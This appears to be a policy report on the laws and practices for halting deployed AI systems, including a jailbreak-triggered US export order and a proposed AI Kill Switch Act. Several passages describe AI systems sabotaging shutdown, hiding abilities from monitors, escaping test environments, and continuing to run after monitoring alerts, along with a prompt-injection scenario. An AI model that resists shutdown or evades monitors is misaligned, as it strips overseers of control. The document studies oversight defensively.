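| Korea, AI law | A breach of safety duties | The violation, which may mean the service | Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation must come first |
| Vietnam, AI law | A serious incident | A running system | The competent state agency | The order must be necessary |
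| China, generative AI rules | The provider refuses to correct a problem, or the case is serious | The service | Several regulators, each under its own statute | Warnings usually come first |

In the EU, an authority that finds a system risky and in breach of the Act must first order the operator to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. The claims agent would handle about 100,000 claims in those three weeks. The authority itself can ban or recall the system only if the operator fails to act. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Article 80 lets the authority examine a system that its provider has declared not to be high-risk, which helps if the vendor has wrongly classified the claims agent that way.

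These powers cover systems already in use, because the Act's definition of "recall" includes disabling a system. An authority can only order the agency or vendor to act, and must rely on them to know how. It may not itself operate the stop control that Article 14 requires the vendor to build. The articles have applied since August 2026, but most of the rules that the claims agent could break do not apply until December 2027.

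Article 93 is the only binding provision in the survey that applies to the general-purpose model a product is built on. A company that defies the Commission risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the Commission had the model withdrawn, every product in Europe that relies on it would stop working unless the vendors had another model ready.

Perez doubts that Korea's emergency shutdown power would work in a real emergency, although it looks like the fastest power. Dozens of officials could use it, and none is in charge. The science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency head might order a company to activate one that doesn't exist. Lost rent money also doesn't count as grounds for using the power. Korea's newer AI law mentions emergency shutdown only to fund research on it.

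Vietnam has the most complete arrangement of any country in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system, and the state can order a suspension even if they have not refused to act. Systems already running in March 2026 have 12 months to comply with the law, or 18 in health, education and finance. During that time, the authority can order a system suspended if it determines that the system risks serious harm. Most other triggers in the survey depend on the company's own judgement or on an authority having already found a breach.

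China's rules are mainly meant to control information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider won't correct the problem. Under rules on human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026, a provider that discovers a major security threat must also restrict or stop the service and save the records, which no other law in the survey requires.

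### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has no law on halting an AI system that is already running. An executive order in early June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for government access to new models but did not authorise mandatory licensing. A week later, the government used export law to force two models offline.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use. Fable 5 added filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon then told the government it had found a *jailbreak*, a way around the filters. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw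 the model, and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

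Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government described its evidence only verbally, and its letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic argued that no company can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would halt almost all new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

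Sacks, by contrast, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. The government published no technical finding, so outsiders could not judge which account was more accurate.

The legal basis was also disputed. Perez describes it as unstated, but Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines it. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which Commerce can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence to export something. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners from every country. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

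Export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Letting someone use a model probably doesn't count as a release, because the user gets answers to prompts but never receives the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Its best argument that use is a release is probably that a rival could collect enough answers to train a similar model. But the rules on releases to foreigners already exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

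Rozenshtein finds the authority at least plausible, since some dangerous answers might themselves be controlled technology. But the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

According to S&P Global, Commerce undersecretary Kessler said that this kind of letter also needs no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

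Access returned in stages. In late June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated jailbreak, and Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the commerce secretary's letter, under which Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Both models were back on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), 19 days after the order.

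Legion LegalTech, a legal software company, asked a federal court on 23 June to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No court ruled on the order, so a future administration could try the same method again.

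If the vendor had built the claims agent on Fable 5, the benefits agency would have lost the agent without warning on a Friday night. An agency outside the United States would have lost it even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, because the order defined foreign nationals to include organisations incorporated abroad. At €8,000 an hour for caseworkers, 19 days without the agent would have cost about €3.6 million, because of a flaw unrelated to benefits. An order limited to cybersecurity requests would have left the claims agent working, though Anthropic might have had to block many harmless programming requests to comply.

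### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the US House of Representatives. The bill would give the US government explicit power to order a stop. The table compares its text with the seven elements of an enforceable duty.

| Element | In the bill |
|---|---|
| Holder | The Secretary of Homeland Security; users and affected persons cannot demand a stop |
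| Duty-bearer | A company that operates the system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if developing the system took over $100 million of computing |
| Trigger | The system sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions or abilities from a monitor, escapes control, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct |
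| Content | Be able to stop the model's output, end user access, suspend one account or pattern of use, and shut the system down; carry out the Secretary's orders |
| Time limit | 15 days to report an incident; "as soon as practicable" to save evidence, notify users and confirm a stop |
| Proof | Saved model weights and operating data, confirmation that the company carried out the order, and a government audit |
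| Remedy | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

The company would carry out the stop itself. The government would not get direct access to developers' servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The Secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before giving an order. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down or moving its customers to an earlier version. Moving to an earlier version would help the benefits agency a great deal, but the Secretary could leave that option out of the rules after considering it.

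The damage trigger is much harder to meet than the "loss of control" trigger. To cause $100 million in damage, the claims agent would have to wrongly suspend roughly 150,000 payments, which would take about two years even if every suspension was a mistake. "Loss of control" has no minimum harm and includes pursuing any goal that the developer or operator did not intend, so a determined Secretary could probably fit many ordinary malfunctions into it. But the Secretary could not order a stop to prevent a first incident, because the order requires a finding that one "has occurred".

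Incidents during structured testing don't count under the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the July attack on Hugging Face began in such a test, although the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left its controlled environment. Even then, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the model involved.

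There is good reason to exempt some test behaviour, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and companies might test less if every failed test could lead to an order to stop. The exemption need only cover behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to decide, no expiry date for the order and no conditions for restarting the system. A company that repaired the fault on the third day would have no clear right to switch the system back on.

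On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Otherwise the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

### Other proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would let the company decide whether to use it. In September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to A News, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected that as a further delay.

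Paul's concern about scope is reasonable, but thresholds like those in H.R. 9917 would address most of it. The greater threat to medical software is a sudden halt to the model it relies on, which is a reason to have backup arrangements.

Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports a different objection from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who said that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and that the law should require monitoring instead. But in September, an OpenAI research model kept running for hours after the company's monitoring raised an alert. Giella also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill that would have the US standards institute write guidelines for identifying agents, monitoring them and revoking their access.

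None of the duties that Saxena lists for the FRONTIER Act amounts to a power to order a halt. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was still rewriting it at the end of November and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Trahan's outline would leave stricter state laws in place, so California or New York might still be able to add their own powers to order a stop.

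Perez wants emergency legislation to also cover the infrastructure that AI systems run on, including cloud hosts and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. A British amendment of May 2026 concerned data centres, but the United Kingdom still had no binding AI statute in July.

### Permits, settlements and court orders

Regulators and courts have stopped AI systems without AI-specific laws. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect. It found the cars unsafe for public roads and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, which Cruise disputed. The suspension had no end date, but the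 department told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement and let it continue testing with safety drivers. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide.

The department could act without going to court because Cruise needed a permit to operate, but an agency needs no permit to run a claims agent. A legislature could create a similar power by making an entry in the public register a condition of using the system and letting the regulator suspend the entry.

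The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has used its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices to make companies delete AI models or stop using AI systems. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' photos. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and had done so more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

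Everalbum closed its app and Rite Aid stopped using its system in 2020, before either settlement. Deleting the models was still useful because a company can otherwise reuse them in its next product.

A court can stop a government's system too. SyRI was a Dutch system that combined government data to flag possible welfare fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using it. In Australia, Deanna Amato's order had covered only her own debt, but the Dutch campaigners got the whole system stopped because they had challenged its legal basis. Their case took nearly two years. Claimants who can't wait that long can ask for a temporary injunction, but American courts generally require a risk of irreparable harm, a test that an eviction is more likely to meet than a late payment.

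Courts also protect companies from stops that are too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, a federal judge blocked the moratorium that June because the department had not explained why one rig's failure meant all the others were dangerous. The department issued a new moratorium with fuller reasons in July and lifted it in October.

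The same reasoning would make it hard to justify halting every company's AI models because one had failed. It would be easier to justify halting every copy of the faulty model because, unlike oil rigs, which differ in equipment and crew, the copies have the same weights and are likely to share the same flaw.

### Safeguards against abuse and needless disruption

A government that can switch off a company's main product can also use that power to punish the company. Rozenshtein notes that the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. The defence secretary celebrated the order against Anthropic, which was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. None of this proves the order was political, and Sacks called it a reluctant last resort, but the government explained too little for anyone to check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario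 Amodei, had argued days earlier that a power to block dangerous models should come with protection against "political favoritism".

Perez proposes that every emergency order identify the activity it stops, limit disruption to other users and state its reasons. Under the proposal, an order would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary, and affected parties would get a prompt review. Neither the June directive nor H.R. 9917 meets all these conditions.

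| Safeguard | June 2026 directive | H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | No details of the security concern | A report to Congress, but no duty to give the company reasons |
| Narrow scope | All foreign nationals, for any use | Action proportionate to the incident |
| Expiry | None reported | None |
| Prompt review | A customer's lawsuit, with no ruling before access returned | A petition within 48 hours, an answer within five days, then a court |

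These safeguards have drawbacks. Published reasons could show attackers how to exploit a flaw, so the authority may need to give the technical part only to the company and the court. An expiry date could let a dangerous system return because an official missed a deadline, but that seems a smaller risk than an order that nobody has to justify again. The order should stay in force during the review, as in H.R. 9917. Otherwise, a company could keep a dangerous system running just by filing a petition. Customers should be able to ask for a review too, because a company that wants good relations with the government may not fight for them.

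An order against the claims agent that met Perez's conditions might read:

> **From 14:00 today, the agency must block its claims agent from suspending housing support on the basis of the national wage register.** Nine people lost their payments because one employer's wages appeared twice, and the vendor cannot yet rule out the same fault elsewhere. The agent may still approve claims. The agency must confirm by 16:00 that its database is rejecting these suspensions. This order expires in 72 hours unless we renew it with new evidence. We will lift it sooner if an independent tester confirms that the agent counts duplicated wages only once. The agency, the vendor and any affected claimant may ask the administrative court to review this order, and the court will decide within 48 hours.

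This order would cost the agency at most about €25,000 in caseworkers' time over the full 72 hours. Halting the whole agent for the same period would cost €576,000 and delay 14,400 claims.

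## Carrying out a stop and deciding when to restart

Somebody has to notice the fault before anyone can order a block on suspensions. After the order, somebody has to handle the claims without the agent, find the people it has already hurt, and decide when to switch it back on.

There is still little official guidance on how to stop an AI system and decide when to restart it. In the United States, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) outlined two planned workstreams in May, one on attacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction. The second focuses on harm to national security and public safety, so a wrongly withheld housing benefit would probably fall outside it. Japan has published more guidance, and older safety regimes already include most of the steps.

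### Where the time goes

Suppose that in June the vendor installs a new version of the model, and the claims agent starts to misread childcare costs. It now gets 5% of claims wrong and pays those people too little or nothing. At 200 claims an hour, it makes 10 wrong decisions an hour. The number of people harmed before the halt is

claims per hour × share wrong × (hours to notice + hours to decide + hours to take effect).

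If the agency needs 48 hours to notice, 6 hours to decide and 6 minutes to carry out the halt, this gives 200 × 0.05 × 54.1 = 541 people.

| Change | Notice | Decide | Take effect | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 hours | 6 hours | 6 minutes | 541 |
| Faster switch | 48 hours | 6 hours | 35 seconds | 540 |
| Faster decision | 48 hours | 1 hour | 6 minutes | 491 |
| Faster detection | 4 hours | 6 hours | 6 minutes | 101 |
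| Half an hour each to notice and decide | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 11 |

If the agency could switch the system off as fast as OpenAI can, it would spare one person, while noticing the problem within four hours would spare 440. Saving a minute helps equally at any stage, so the agency should work on shortening the longest stage.

The time limits in the last row are adapted from OpenAI's own. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run. This default shortens the decision time because nobody has to prove a fault before pausing. But the first 30 minutes start only when a monitor detects something, so they would never start if the monitor didn't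 check childcare costs.

Noticing a problem within four hours need not be expensive, because two or three caseworkers can check 15 random decisions an hour at ten minutes each. After four hours they will have checked 60, with a 95% chance that at least one is wrong. They also have to recognise the problem when they see it. Perez recounts that before a toxic gas release killed four workers at a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, control room staff received several alarms and attributed them to a familiar drainage problem.

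The stop switch matters more when harm grows every second or when software already detects the problem and decides whether to stop. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so halting in 35 seconds instead of six minutes would have saved it roughly $54 million. A delivery van at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second, which leaves no time to call a manager. Such a machine must be able to stop itself, and the law can limit its speed so that it can stop in time.

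### The steps and who carries them out

| Step | Who is responsible | What it means for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Agency, with the vendor's monitoring tools | Checks find wrong childcare costs |
| Verify the order | Agency's shift manager | The manager confirms who gave it and that they have the authority |
| Halt | Agency, vendor and host | The database rejects commands, the vendor ends the program, and the host blocks restarts |
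| Confirm | Agency | No commands reach the database for 15 minutes |
| Preserve evidence | Vendor, host and model company | They copy the logs, waiting tasks, instructions and model version |
| Switch to a fallback | Agency | Provisional payments begin |
| Inform | Agency and vendor | Claimants hear from the agency, the regulator and other customers from the vendor |
| Repair | Agency, with records from the vendor | People get the money they lost |
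| Fix | Vendor and model company | They correct the reading of childcare costs |
| Validate | Independent tester | The tester checks the fix on past claims |
| Restart in stages | Agency's head, or the authority that ordered the halt | Low-risk claims come first |

Several steps overlap. The agency should start provisional payments while engineers are still copying logs, for example.

The manager should verify an order more carefully if it costs more to carry out. A block on suspensions costs about €350 an hour, so the manager can impose it immediately and check the caller's authority afterwards. A full halt justifies calling back first, on a number from a list. If nobody answers, the block on suspensions should stay in place. Railways had a similar default in 1898. Perez describes a rule that required a driver who heard a warning charge explode on the track to stop, then proceed cautiously,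 and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

The person who reported the problem also needs a response. In 2013 a motor fault filled a London Underground carriage with smoke at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm and it worked, but they saw no response and nobody told them it had worked, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. A claimant who presses "hold" should see within seconds that her payment is safe, or she may borrow money she doesn't need.

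A halt can easily destroy evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe a Tencent Cloud service that gives each agent session its own virtual machine and clears the machine's memory when the session ends. Clearing the memory protects privacy, but a halt that ends the session could also erase the information the agent was working from. The host should therefore freeze and copy the machine before closing it, provided the agent can no longer reach the payments database.

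The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes a hypothetical incident without such records. A planning agent reads a report containing a hidden instruction and ships goods in the middle of the night. The developer says its model is normal, the provider says the command was unexpected, and the user never learns the cause. The book assesses systems by how well staff can observe them and how precisely staff can control them. Staff who can stop a system but can't see what went wrong tend to stop too much of it. The book recommends halting the smallest possible part, such as one tool or one module.

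That is sensible advice, but the book illustrates its concept with invented scenarios and doesn't test it. In its ideal version, an AI "incident judge" works out the cause and contains the damage before any human steps in. Halting automatically could save hours. Letting the same software decide when to restart would be riskier, because it would switch a faulty system back on if its diagnosis were wrong.

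### Lac-Mégantic and the meaning of a safe state

Late on 5 July 2013, a locomotive engineer parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope in Quebec, seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Runaway and main-track derailment* (2014) reports that the engineer set some hand brakes and went to a hotel, leaving one locomotive running, which kept the air brakes supplied. Shortly before midnight, that locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut its fuel and electrical power, in keeping with the railway's instructions, then put out the fire and left.

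With no engine running, the air slowly leaked out of the brakes. At about one in the morning the train rolled downhill, reached 65 miles an hour and derailed in the town centre, killing 47 people. About an hour and a half later, some of the locomotives rolled back towards the town before railway officials tightened their hand brakes.

Railway rules required hand brakes alone to be capable of holding a train. JOIFF's *Incident Report* (2014) explains that the engineer had tested them with the locomotive's air brakes still on, which gave the false impression that the hand brakes were enough. The shutdown was one of many causes; Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report Lists Many Contributing Factors in Lac-Megantic Derailment* (2014) puts the number of contributing factors at 18. But the firefighters could not tell from the fire that the burning engine was also holding the train.

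An AI agent can hold things in place too. Suppose the claims agent renews emergency housing payments every Friday. If the agency halts it on Thursday, those payments lapse, although the agent has made no new mistake. For an agent with unfinished tasks, a safe state therefore needs at least four things:

- no waiting command, timer or helper agent can still act;
- no payment or service that people need depends on the halted agent;
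- a named person has taken over each unfinished task and knows its deadline;
- nobody can restart the agent by accident.

Current practice is weakest on the first of these. Bengio and colleagues leave to future research how to retire agents safely, including how to end helper agents and background tasks while preserving the audit evidence. The fourth has a direct railway precedent. After the derailment, Canada ordered railways to protect unattended locomotive cabs from intruders and remove the reverser, the handle that sets the direction of travel. The vendor can do the equivalent by cancelling the agent's logins.

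The agency also has to test the safe state with the agent completely off. If the vendor leaves the agent's scheduler running during the test, the emergency payments will go out as usual and the test will repeat the engineer's mistake.

### Fallback services and mistaken stops

The childcare fault affects approvals as well as suspensions, so blocking suspensions is not enough. Replacing the agent entirely with caseworkers would cost €8,000 an hour to prevent ten errors worth at most €6,100, so the agency needs a cheaper fallback.

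One option is to pay existing claimants last month's amount for now. If 70% of the day's 4,800 claims come from existing claimants, caseworkers have 1,440 left to assess. At an hour per claim, that would take 180 staff working eight-hour shifts. If only a quarter of those claims are urgent because rent is due or the household has no money, 45 staff can handle them and the rest can wait a few days. The agency would have to train these staff beforehand and let them practise, since people who have spent two years only confirming the agent's decisions may no longer know how to assess a claim.

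The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests switching to an alternative model, which would be better still if an earlier version read childcare costs correctly and the model company kept that version available. Switching would not have helped with Northgate Bakery's duplicated wages, because the error was in the register and another model might well have counted them twice too.

Some alarms will be false. If the agency replaces the whole agent with caseworkers for six hours and then finds nothing wrong, it will have spent €48,000. The agency should normally bear this cost, because it chose to automate and can budget for occasional false alarms. If a defective monitoring tool raised the alarm, the vendor should pay. Claimants should get any delayed money in full, and the manager who acted in good faith should face no penalty.

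A government's mistaken orders can do much more damage. After the US moratorium on deepwater drilling in 2010, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites an estimate of roughly 60,000 lost jobs on the Gulf Coast, though the oil spill and the stricter rules that followed probably caused some of those losses. If a regulator had to compensate every company it stopped, it might hardly ever act, but compensation seems fair where a court finds that the regulator had no reasonable grounds for its order.

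### Repairing the harm done before the halt

When the agent stops after 54.1 hours, nobody knows which 541 people it has underpaid. It has handled 10,820 claims, and 40 caseworkers each checking one an hour would need 34 working days to review them all. If the log records childcare costs in a separate field, a search might narrow the list to 1,500 claims, which the same staff could review in under five days. Earlier detection also shortens the review, because a halt after 10.1 hours leaves 2,020 claims to check.

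People with rent due can't wait for the review to finish, so the agency should restore their previous payments first and work out the exact amounts later. It should then pay everyone the arrears without making them apply, refund late fees and overdraft charges, and correct any letters the agent sent to landlords or employers. The time limit for an appeal should restart from the date of the corrected decision.

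EU law gives claimants only partial help with losses beyond the missing benefit. Article 82 of the GDPR provides compensation for material and non-material damage, but the claimant must show that a breach of the regulation caused her loss. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not the cost of a missed rent payment. A legislature could require the agency to pay a fixed sum for each day an automated error leaves someone without a benefit. The agency could then recover the money from the vendor if the vendor caused the fault, and the claimant would not have to wait for that dispute to be settled.

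### The grounding and return of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has the most complete model for restarting a system that a regulator has halted. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March.

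The delay in grounding the Boeing 737 MAX was mainly in deciding to do it. AIN (2019) reports that the FAA had warned on 7 November, four months before the second crash, that a faulty sensor could cause the aircraft's automated flight control to force it into a dive. According to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019), the FAA kept saying after the second crash that the aircraft was safe, while dozens of countries grounded it.

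The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX without having established what caused the crashes. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites new information from the wreckage and refined satellite data, which together showed "some similarities" between the crashes and a possible shared cause. Boeing recommended the grounding that day while declaring full confidence in the aircraft, so a company can support a halt without admitting a fault.

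Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but not take off again. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers for storage, repairs and testing. The order had no end date and applied until the FAA found it was no longer necessary.

The main conditions for the aircraft's return appear in FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

| Date | Condition | Who judged it |
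|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Tests of the crew's workload | FAA, with crews from four airlines |
| Week of 29 June 2020 | Certification flights | FAA and Boeing |
| 13 August 2020 | Final tests of how the software handles failures | FAA |
| 14 September 2020 | Final audit of how Boeing developed the software | FAA |
| 22 September 2020 | Review of pilot training | Regulators from the US, Brazil, Canada and Europe |
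| 17 November 2020 | Final report on the fixes | Experts who had no part in the original certification |
| 17 November 2020 | Approval of the new design | FAA |

The public could comment on the design changes and the training. The head of the FAA also flew the aircraft for two hours, which may have reassured passengers but could prove little about a rare sensor failure.

The FAA lifted its grounding order on the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020) calls it the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history. Operators still had to make the required corrections to each existing US aircraft before it could fly, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020). Pilots needed new training, and the FAA individually inspected each aircraft built during the grounding. American Airlines resumed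 MAX flights on 29 December, while Southwest planned to wait until March, according to Law360's *Aviation Watch*.

The Ethiopian investigation was still open when the aircraft returned to service. The FAA required proof that the hazard was gone, which is a more useful condition than a complete history of the accident. The process was weaker in that the same regulator approved both the original design and the repair. The outside experts reduced this problem, but FLYING's *FAA Approves 737 Max Service* (2020) reports that victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader still criticised the review and the FAA's alleged closeness to Boeing.

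### Restarting the claims agent

A benefits agency can't spend 20 months on a software fault, and it doesn't need to because, unlike an airline, it can safely test the repaired agent on past cases. The tester can run the agent on a copy of the 10,820 claims, with no access to real payments. The agent should get the 541 wrong decisions right without introducing errors in the other 10,279. The tester should run the full test more than once, in case the agent's answers vary.

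The agent should then work on new claims while caseworkers still decide them. If it gets *n* randomly chosen claims right in a row, the agency can be about 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 claims without an error, the rate is probably under 1%, which could still mean up to 48 wrong decisions a day at full speed. After 3,000, it is probably under 0.1%, or up to about five wrong decisions a day. Reaching 3,000 claims takes just over six days at 20 claims an hour, a tenth of the usual flow.

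After that, the agency could let the agent approve claims by itself at full speed, and finally restore its power to cut or suspend payments. OpenAI used a similar order after its pause in August 2026. It kept many jobs paused until it had moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also came back in stages.

The vendor should try a repaired version at one agency before sending it to the others, because a software update can spread a bad repair to every copy as quickly as a good one. The same speed makes it tempting to skip the stages. In 2023, for example, Tesla recalled two million cars over their driver assistance by sending them an update, and Perez notes that none had to leave the road.

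A tester chosen by the regulator should report on the repair, so that the vendor does not certify its own work. The agency's head, rather than a shift manager with a growing backlog, should decide when to restart, sign the decision and publish the reasons. If an authority ordered the halt, that authority should also have to lift it. The agency should keep its 45 fallback caseworkers available until the agent has run through a full monthly payment cycle, because some faults appear only when rent is due.

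## Testing whether the duties work in practice

The benefits agency could have a logging policy, a letter template and a stop button and still fail the woman whose housing support it suspended. An inspector who read only the agency's documents would not notice. To find out whether a duty works, a tester has to rely on it as a claimant or a shift manager would, then check the result against a record that the person under test doesn't control. If the tester orders a halt, for example, the payments database should show when the agent's last command arrived.

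Hardly anyone has tested the AI-specific duties in practice, because most are new or have been postponed. The closest evidence comes from past AI incidents, a New York City law on hiring software, and experiments in which researchers sent companies requests under privacy law.

### What happened in 1,213 AI incidents

Perez's incident study uses the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version listed 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. AI was incidental to the harm in 187 of these, which left 1,213. For each one, the models recorded what had stopped the system and, if nothing had, whether anything could have.

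Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. The study counts a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but the study still counts the incident as one without a stop.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
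| A government agency's order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud host | 34 |
| An automatic technical stop inside the system | 32 |
| **Total** | **241** |

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have halted the system and didn't. In the other 632, either no one had the legal authority to stop it (506) or the technology to do so was missing (126). For AI agents, the technology was missing more often (30 incidents) than the authority (5). Authority was the missing element in 92% of the cases of economic harm but only 20% of the cases of physical harm.

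The claims agent is an AI agent that causes economic harm, so these patterns lead to opposite predictions about which element it is likely to lack. Only six of the 30 agent cases involved software agents, so the agency can't settle the question from the study and has to test both the switch and the manager's power to use it.

The 80% figure does not measure how often stop controls fail, because the database lists only events that went wrong and became public. When a manager halts a faulty system in time, the halt goes unreported, and nobody knows how often this happens.

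The coding is also uncertain. In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez corrects these figures for agreement by chance and gets scores of 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction lowers scores sharply when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult, and changed the coding of five, so two models from rival companies can make the same mistake.

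Perez counts deepfakes as legal gaps, arguing that there is no legal duty and no remedy that works across borders. The finding that authority is missing more often than technology depends heavily on this rule. If 191 of the 506 legal gaps had been counted as technical, technical gaps would have outnumbered legal ones. Informational harms, one of the main categories for deepfakes, make up 236 of the 506. The rule doesn't affect the 80% figure, and it can hardly affect the split for agents, where only five cases count as legal gaps.

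Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. One was a Cruise robotaxi that drove away from a police officer in 2022. The data end before the July attack on Hugging Face, and resistance may become more common. But in 340 incidents, people had a way to stop the system and didn't use it, so a drill should test the staff at least as thoroughly as the software.

### New York City's hiring law

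New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check them every year for differences in outcomes by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation.

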